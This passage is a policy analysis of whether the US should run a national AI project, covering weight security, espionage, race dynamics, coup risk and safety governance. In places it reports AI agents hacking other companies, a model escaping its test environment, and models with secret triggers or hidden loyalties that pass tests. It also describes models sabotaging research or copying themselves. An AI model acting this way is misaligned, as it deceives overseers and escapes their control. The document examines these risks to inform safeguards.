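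An agency also could not simply buy an automated researcher and try Curran's idea on its own computers. Cowen noted that Anthropic's released version of Mythos strictly limited requests about improving AI. The government would have to get a version without those limits, either by agreement with the company or by taking the weights.

Curran's reply is therefore wrong about late 2026, although it could become right fairly soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even before then, partial automation weakens Cowen's point, because a government that took over a laboratory might be able to continue with a fraction of its staff. It would most need the people who choose the experiments and can tell when a result is wrong, and they would also find it easiest to leave.

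## Could the government protect a project from theft and sabotage?

A researcher who quit a federal AI project would take much of its knowledge about training models with her. The project would also have to guard its model weights from thieves, and its chips and power equipment from saboteurs. It would need to protect its training data too, because an attacker who slipped poisoned text into the data might cause the finished model to misbehave when given a secret signal.

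Any large company has to guard against criminals and dishonest employees. A national project would also have to guard against the best foreign intelligence services, which would have strong reasons to make it a top target.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government, published a report with a scale for how well a developer protects its model weights. Each security level (SL) describes the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company that worked on the report, counts 38 ways to attack the weights.

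| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time a company would need, estimated in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not estimated |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Not estimated |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | About one year |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | Two to three years |
| SL5 | Those services' top-priority operations | At least five years, with government help |

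The time estimates come from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that not all leading companies had reached even SL3 by mid-2026. According to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, companies do not publicly state which level they have reached, so outsiders can't easily check. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and would benefit if they bought more. The authors disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

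The fullest public description of SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from the AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Under the standard, the weights would stay in a sealed part of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only software that the developer had tested and signed could run there.

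They would also physically limit how fast data could leave, so that a thief who got past every other defence would still need a long time to copy the weights. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the outgoing link carried one megabit a second, sending the whole file would take about 185 days, and guards might notice the theft well before then.

The buildings would follow the construction standard for rooms where the government handles its most sensitive intelligence, with shielding to contain stray radio signals from the equipment. Staff could enter the most secure areas only in pairs. The chips would also have to change, because manufacturers do not design today's AI chips to resist physical tampering. New security features take years to develop, so a project would have to request them long before it bought the chips.

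The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Gekker and colleagues estimate that this takes at least five years, which would mean 2031 at the earliest, or 2032 for a project that started from nothing in early 2027. If they are right, Aschenbrenner's Project would train its first models before it could protect them from the Chinese spies he worries about.

The draft also makes it harder for a project to spread its chips over several sites in order to get enough electricity. Thiergart and colleagues would have any data transfer above the limit carried by hand on encrypted drives, and they concede that this might make training across distant sites infeasible. A project could therefore have to choose between SL5 security and the largest training run its chips allowed.

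### Research methods

Limiting outgoing data doesn't stop someone from revealing a technique in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines how developers could protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of discoveries could match a model's performance with roughly a third of the computing it would otherwise need.

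Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways such knowledge could leak. The experts they consulted rated human leaks, such as careless talk at a conference, as highly feasible for even weak attackers to exploit. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know a whole method. Against a leading state, a developer might also need isolated buildings and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to disrupt research more than protecting weights would, because researchers have to talk about their work, while weights can stay locked in one place.

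Ordinary hiring checks have already failed. Gekker and colleagues cite the conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They also describe North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies.

### Claims in *America's Superintelligence Project*

The most alarming account of these weaknesses is *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Harris and Harris (2025) of the consultancy Gladstone AI. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, former government hackers, data-centre builders, constitutional lawyers, and staff of the leading AI companies. Nearly all the interviewees are anonymous.

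In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One of the former soldiers said he could destroy a key component for under $20,000, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris sensibly redacted the method, but this means readers can't check the claim. If it is true, fixing the problem doesn't require a national project, because they put the cost of a fix at a few hundred thousand dollars, which any owner of such a building could afford.

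Their claims about supply chains are easier to check. They report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the small controller chips that monitor servers, even when a server is off, which market data could confirm or refute. They also warn that nearly all the capacity for packaging AI chips, the step that joins them to their memory, is in Taiwan. A plant planned for Arizona will not be finished until 2028, and its announced capacity is only about a tenth of TSMC's target for that year. Their claim that manufacturers are "known" to have put back-door electronics in Chinese-made transformers is less convincing, because they link to a Christian Broadcasting Network story and not to an inspection report. A federal project would use the companies' suppliers, so it would have the same supply-chain weaknesses.

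The personnel claims are the hardest to judge. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them unnoticed. He said managers knew and did nothing for months. A researcher at a leading company said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad. The most serious claim Harris and Harris make is that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. This is the judgement of former officials rather than a count of spies caught. The Google case shows that such theft happens, but it doesn't establish how widespread it is.

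People who have spent their careers breaking into buildings and networks are good judges of whether an attack is possible, but less reliable on how likely it is, because that depends on what foreign governments want and what retaliation they fear. But the study's general conclusion, that private companies can't yet resist a determined state, agrees with RAND's work. One of its experts thought in April 2025 that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years. Fifteen months later, Gekker and colleagues estimated two to three years. The two estimates came from different people, but there is no sign that the companies were catching up.

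### Spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project used many of the protections that Harris and Harris recommend. The Army built in remote places, investigated its workers, censored the mail at Los Alamos and told most employees only what their own jobs required.

Soviet intelligence still penetrated the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the implosion design at Los Alamos and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had arrived at 18, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed on information separately. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

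Stricter citizenship rules would not have stopped Hall or Greenglass, who were both born in New York. A check for debts would probably have missed Hall, Greenglass and Fuchs, since they acted mainly out of political sympathy. Fuchs had become a British citizen and came with the British team. Groves relied on Britain's assurance that Fuchs was safe, although British security officers had received reports of his communist past. If allies joined an American AI project, careless vetting by any one of them could expose its secrets.

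The Army's secrecy had some success. As far as anyone knows, Germany and Japan never placed a spy inside the project, and investigators confirmed no enemy sabotage. The closest thing to an attack came in March 1945, when a Japanese balloon bomb happened to hit a power line and briefly shut down the reactors at Hanford. But Soviet intelligence had been following the project for years by the time Harry Truman received a full briefing on the bomb, after he became president that April.

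Government agencies still lose secrets. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The following May, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used one of these tools to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The NSA has never publicly explained how it lost the tools. They resemble model weights more closely than bomb designs do, because others could copy the files and use them within weeks. The NSA now decides which AI models are "covered" under the June 2026 order, so it has seen results that would be valuable to a foreign government.

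### What federal agencies could add

The government can still do several things that companies can't. Intelligence agencies know from secret sources which foreign services are trying to steal AI research and how they operate. Their hackers can test a company's defences with techniques that private testers don't have. The Energy Department has guarded nuclear secrets at its laboratories for decades. The government can also impose sanctions on a thief's sponsors, although Gekker and colleagues say no office is responsible for deciding how the United States would respond to an attack on its AI companies.

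Clearances are another advantage, but experts disagree about how large it is. A federal investigation covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, and lying to investigators can be a crime. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can match this. Harris and Harris think good private firms could do better, and faster, because the official process leaves out much of what is publicly available online. Both could be right, since a private firm may search public records more thoroughly, but only the government can compare an applicant's contacts with its files on foreign spies. A project could use both kinds of vetting.

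Investigators can also be too suspicious. Harris and Harris say China's security ministry pressures people of Chinese descent, including some US citizens, through relatives in China. They also acknowledge how much Chinese researchers have contributed to American AI. In 1950 US officials revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, because they suspected he was a communist. They let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme. A project that treated ancestry as evidence of disloyalty could also drive away researchers.

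The government could provide most of this help without owning or directing a project. It could brief staff at private companies, sponsor their clearances and test the companies' networks. Even Harris and Harris would mostly limit government to supervising the project, with companies building the models. The stronger case for direct government control is that companies have little reason to pay for SL5, because it would slow their research and much of the benefit would go to the country rather than their shareholders. The government could deal with that too, by paying for the security.

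### One target or five

Merging the companies would reduce the risk of theft in one way, because a thief would have fewer places to try. Suppose each of five developers had an independent 10 percent chance of losing its best weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. A single project with the same defences would have a 10 percent chance, and even if more attacks tripled that to 30 percent, the risk would still be lower.

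Sabotage, by contrast, is a greater danger to a single project. With the same 10 percent risk for each developer, the chance that saboteurs would stop all five in one year is one in 100,000, whereas a single project could lose everything in one attack. The true advantage of having five is smaller because real attacks are not independent, and one bad component could affect every developer. But a country with one project would have no other developer to fall back on. Theft from a single project would also be worse, because the thief would get the combined discoveries of all five companies. These are reasons to take seriously Hastings-Woodhouse's warning that a poorly secured central project could do more harm than the present arrangement.

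Harris and Harris expect a large data centre for superintelligence to attract sabotage and perhaps military attack, and would build it far from cities to limit casualties. They also say nobody could hide its electricity use. They propose disrupting rival projects with offensive operations from the start. Many of the people who told them this was necessary had spent their careers running such operations. A foreign government that discovered such an operation would have a new reason to attack the American site, so the policy could easily provoke sabotage instead of preventing it.

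Secrecy can also hide dangerous mistakes from the people who could correct them. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because the Army had not told them what the material was for. Los Alamos sent him to explain the danger, and he persuaded the officers that the plant could not be safe unless its staff understood the danger too. In an AI project whose teams cannot share information, a team that saw a model behave strangely might not know that another team had seen the same thing.

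### Models as insiders

Security has to stop AI models from getting out as well as stop spies from getting in. In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked into other companies' systems, causing harm without anyone stealing their weights. Harris and Harris describe an earlier case in which OpenAI's o1-preview escaped the software environment meant to contain it after its testers made a mistake.

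Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider threat. Many of the same defences apply, since a network with no outside connection blocks both models and thieves. But their first draft includes no measures specifically for misbehaving models, and keeping such models away from sensitive work would be difficult. The draft's main example is a laboratory close to automating its own research, where models would write code and run experiments all day. Thiergart and colleagues would confine those experiments to areas without access to the most valuable weights.

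Federal agencies have much less experience guarding against untrustworthy AI models than against human spies. A background check can't show whether a model is trustworthy, and an AI agent may do damage faster than a guard can react. Harris and Harris suggest that no one should be alone when questioning a highly persuasive model, and that a technical expert with real authority over the models' use should report directly to the project's leader. Most of the people qualified for that job work at the AI companies.

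## Would a single national project make AI safer or more dangerous?

A national project could be secure against theft and sabotage and still make the world less safe if it frightened a rival into war or gave its leaders too much power. Most arguments about this concern a centralised project, since a federal laboratory that trained models alongside AI companies would only add one more competitor.

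The fullest comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research nonprofit Forethought. Forethought guesses that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it is much more confident that nobody should be sure either way.

### Racing at home and abroad

A company that spends six extra months testing a model can lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. If all American frontier researchers worked for one project, they would have no domestic rival to beat. The project could also pool the companies' chips, which by Berg and Ho's figures would give it a head start of about a year. Its leaders could then use part of their lead over China for safety research. Forethought thinks the best time to slow down would be between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI would first threaten human survival and safety work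 would be especially valuable.

Ending domestic competition might help less than it seems. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Forethought adds that competition sometimes makes developers more careful, because they examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a centralised project, everyone able to find such a flaw might work for the organisation that built the system.

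The American lead might not grow if Beijing responded by merging its own developers. China could also try harder to steal the model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Forethought concedes that China may lack the computing power to keep up, and this is probably the weakest point in its argument. American companies own most of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks, so China would have far less even if it pooled all its chips. But a larger lead would improve safety only if the project's leaders were willing to use it to pause, and a president who had persuaded Congress to pay for a race against China would find that politically hard.

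*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes a more radical objection. It argues that anyone who accepts two premises borrowed from people who favour a race should not want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper does not defend either premise.

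One argument that a single national project would be dangerous is based on nuclear deterrence. China and Russia can deter an American attack because they could strike back with nuclear missiles. If superintelligence could disable those missiles, an American project to build it would threaten their deterrent and give them a reason to attack its data centres before it succeeded. They might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

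Katzke and Futerman see three ways a project could avoid this danger, each of which undermines the case for the project. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but it could hardly hide so many chips and so much electricity use. Or China might expect to win, but a race that close would leave no time for caution.

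Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage would restrain both sides. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In Hastings-Woodhouse's account, states would start with measures such as spying and cyberattacks and escalate if those failed.

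Such deterrence works only if each government can see how far the other has progressed and can reliably damage its project. Satellite images can be used to count data centres but not to detect a better training method. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites David Abecassis's analysis of the changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. It also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

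People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate it with points. Both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to print these last two numbers in the wrong order, but only this reading fits their argument.)

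If the US government thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth an average of 10*p* points for the US, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even a fairly suspicious government should hold back.

The points are only illustrative, however, and the result depends heavily on how much a government thinks it would gain by winning. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, *p* would have to be above one half. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman put the gain low because the winner might still lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

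They also give an example in which racing makes sense. In it, the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will race. A leader who trusts American engineers and distrusts Beijing could easily reach similar numbers.

Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide the missing trust, because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That claim is hard to accept now that companies train their best models for ordinary customers. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace of what the chips had been computing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could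 lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but governments would need a way to verify that too.

*The Manhattan Trap* is most persuasive as a reply to Aschenbrenner, who accepts its premise about military advantage. It is much less persuasive against someone who expects AI to improve gradually and wants a single project for better security. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if progress is gradual, other countries can probably keep up, and nobody gains the decisive advantage that would justify an attack.

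### Who could misuse the project

A few chief executives, whom voters can't remove, now make decisions about AI that could affect everyone. A government project would at least answer to a president, Congress and the courts. Supporters of public control think these institutions could stop a company's leaders from using superintelligence to take power.

Those institutions depend on people who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a leader could have them trained to obey him personally and would need far fewer supporters. A few insiders might also train a model to secretly favour them and behave normally in tests. If they used that model to build its successors, the hidden loyalty could spread to every later system, including military ones.

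This could happen in a private company too, but Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with a single project, because no rival developer would have the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty or an equally capable model to use in defence. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. The least certain premise is that armies and governments would hand so much work to AI without adequate checks. Forethought expects competition between militaries to push them into it, but generals have strong reasons to distrust weapons that might obey someone else.

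Officials could misuse AI against voters without attempting a coup, such as by watching critics or producing propaganda. Competition gives some protection against this. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance, whereas employees of a federal project who objected might only be able to resign. But the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI, so one company's refusal does little to restrain a government with other suppliers.

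Good design might reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests limiting the project to initial training and safety testing, and requiring it to let competing companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought would also put different teams in charge of different stages of training, and ensure that nobody could command enough military AI to stage a coup. Independent auditors would check each model for hidden goals, though they would need extensive access. In an experiment Forethought cites, a team that could only query a model missed its hidden objective, while teams with access to the training data found it.

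Forethought doubts that such rules would last. Companies share their models because they would lose customers if they didn't, whereas a single project would share its models only as long as policy required. Once the project became powerful enough, perhaps nobody could enforce that policy.

Keeping several companies doesn't fully solve the problem either, because one might automate its research and leave the others far behind. As one remedy, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as more chips.

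Spreading powerful models more widely creates a different risk. The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that once other developers can match Mythos's hacking abilities, a smaller group could disrupt a country at a critical moment. Forethought therefore proposes that the most dangerous abilities be withheld from the public but available to several trusted bodies, such as auditors and both the executive branch and Congress.

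The choice also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) below 10 percent, and say a higher risk could outweigh their concerns about concentrated power. Someone who put the risk at 50 percent, and believed a single project would halve it, might reasonably accept a higher risk of a coup.

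### Caution, concealment and the power to stop

One developer should be easier to halt than five. Existing law gives officials no clear way to stop private companies from training models, but a president could order a federal project to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a single project could apply one set of safety limits without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. Companies have made their own promises to pause, but she notes that one version of Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer got ahead.

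This advantage exists only if the project has no private competitors left, and an American halt would not stop China. It also depends on the people in charge wanting to stop. Work on the atomic bomb continued after the Allies learned how little progress Germany had made. Officials who halt their own project have to explain why it went wrong, while a regulator can present halting a company's model as a success.

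If a national project is secret, the people running it may prefer to hide safety problems. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins, but the public might never learn of a similar failure in a classified project.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised project, based partly on interviews with experts. The table's last column lists weaknesses she admits and others that seem likely.

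| Feature | What it does | Who would enforce it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Makes staff report dangerous abilities quickly and lets them dissent safely | Project leaders, backed by whistleblower law | Tests miss an ability, or staff fear retaliation |
| Pause protocols | Let technical staff or the president stop a training run | A designated employee carries out the order | Someone uses a pause as sabotage, or leaders restart too soon |
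| Board oversight | Requires approval for larger training runs and risky internal uses | Civilian experts with legal powers from Congress | The president appoints compliant members |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the danger | Possibly a special inspector general | Few auditors understand AI, and risk estimates are unreliable |
| Geopolitics division | Tracks China's progress and plans for crises | An office separate from the developers, perhaps in the Pentagon | Poor intelligence exaggerates the threat |
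| Verification project | Develops ways to check compliance with an AI treaty | An Energy Department laboratory, with help from Nvidia | The technology arrives too late |
| Automated research plan | Limits how far AI may speed up AI research | The board | Human reviewers can't keep up with the work |

The pause protocol is the most detailed. An engineer who suspected that a model was trying to break out of its training environment could have the run stopped at once. The employee who carried out the order would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and monitoring teams. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume. Toyota uses a similar system in its factories, where any production worker can pull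 a cord to stop the line.

Each major step in a model's development, such as the start of training or the model's first use inside the project, would also need approval from a supermajority of the board. Staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Nuclear regulators similarly require evidence that a reactor's design would lead to a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

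Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. A board that followed its own rules would therefore probably have to stop the project until researchers could write one. She accepts this delay, but a president who had promised to beat China might not.

The board's independence is therefore its most important protection, and the hardest to guarantee. Hastings-Woodhouse models the board's appointments partly on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members need Senate confirmation. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said Trump had acted without cause. Trump had already dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general that January. Congress could give the AI board's members stronger protection against dismissal, but the Supreme Court has become sceptical of laws that limit a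 president's power to fire officials.

Private companies could adopt many of these features too, including the pause protocol and safety cases, and Congress could require them to. The seven features are therefore more a guide to running a project well than an argument for having only one. Hastings-Woodhouse also leaves most of the danger of concentrated power out of her analysis, so a project with all seven features would still need separate safeguards against a coup.

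### Elected control, secrecy and interference

Some people want public control of AI even if the government would be no better at safety. They think a technology that could transform work and war should belong to the public, and that elected officials should decide how to develop it.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman makes this case from the left. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, a researcher who still works at Anthropic despite putting the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Ackerman writes that outsiders can't tell whether such people are building an extinction machine or helping to inflate share prices. He considers ownership a question of sovereignty and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act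 to take the companies without paying their owners.

He is right that the public has no good way to check what the companies say. He is less fair to Anthropic's draft bill. Its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries determines when the government could block a model, but he presents it as the number a model should be allowed to cause.

Ackerman's legal plan is even weaker, because the Act no longer lets the government seize property and the Constitution requires compensation. He also objects that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, but a nationalised developer could easily end up under the Pentagon. Public ownership would give voters more control only if their representatives could see what the project was doing and change it.

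Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He rejects every form of government ownership, from nationalisation to equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also sees a danger to free speech, based on the history of government control over communications technology. He would deal with AI's risks through broad-based taxes and general regulation.

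Thierer's argument about innovation gets some support from DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, whose managers neglected the line of research that led to today's models. His concern about speech is also serious, because a government that ran the only frontier developer could influence how its models described the government to voters. But he rejects a public fund with 5 percent of OpenAI's shares and no votes for largely the same reasons as a centralised project, although the fund would interfere with competition far less. Markets also rely on trial and error, which works badly if one error could be irreversible, and someone who fears superintelligence may welcome slower innovation.

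Elections do little to legitimise a project that voters know nothing about. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project racing to build advanced AI would necessarily work quickly, in secret and without public input. Supporters of a national project could reply that it can publish its safety rules, budget and serious failures while keeping its model weights and methods secret. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Pentagon's inspector general already reports findings to Congress twice a year, and that the public can read them within 60 days, except for material that would endanger national security.

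Recent experience suggests officials would not volunteer much more. The White House kept secret even its framework for reviewing private companies' models. A scientist on a national project might also hesitate to tell the president that the project was unsafe, remembering how quickly Collin Burns lost his job at CAISI.

### Companies, governments and allies compared

An allied project might avoid some of the problems of a purely American one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares private development, a national project, and a partnership between the United States and allied governments and companies. It ranks them on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

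| Property | Meaning | Companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it shares the benefits broadly | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves can't take the model and misuse it | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Developers release AI only after rigorous tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It avoids harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not risk violent conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
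| Not prone to misuse | Its owners are unlikely to use AI against other people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could realistically happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield rates companies poorly on safety because they have to release products quickly and don't bear all the harm from an accident. He thinks a national project could impose the strictest security, but would concentrate power and alarm other countries. In a joint project, allies could contribute money, chips and researchers, which would give the project a clear lead and more time for testing. Their involvement would also make a surprise attack harder to plan, because the US government would have to persuade several partners without any of them revealing the plan. He considers a joint project the least likely to happen.

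These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. The rankings also don't show how large the differences are. A national project would get the same rank whether it was slightly or vastly more secure than a company.

Belfield does not add up his ranks, but doing so gives the allied project 10 points and the national project and companies 16 each, with lower scores being better. The tie depends on how he divided up the properties. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" overlap a good deal, since both depend on whether rivals feel threatened, and counting them as one would give the national project 13 points and companies 14. Someone who worried mainly about war or the abuse of power would still prefer companies to a national project.

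The allied project's high ranks for preserving peace and preventing misuse are the most doubtful. Belfield expects the US government to consult its partners but make the final decisions without giving them a vote. The machines would be in the United States, under American security. He thinks allies would still have influence because they could withdraw, and because the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control essential parts of the chip supply chain. That influence would be strongest before they delivered the chips. Congress could also end the partnership, as it quickly ended the nuclear partnership with Britain after the Second World War. China might also see a coalition of American allies as more threatening than the United States alone.

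Other researchers have considered joint development by governments, but the idea is still at an early stage. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) consists mostly of unfinished work that the organisation did not plan to continue. Belfield suggests that allies begin with a pilot project, jointly ordering the next generation of chips and training one frontier model, and invest more only if it succeeds. A pilot would also show them whether the US government takes their objections seriously before they rely on the US for their most advanced AI.
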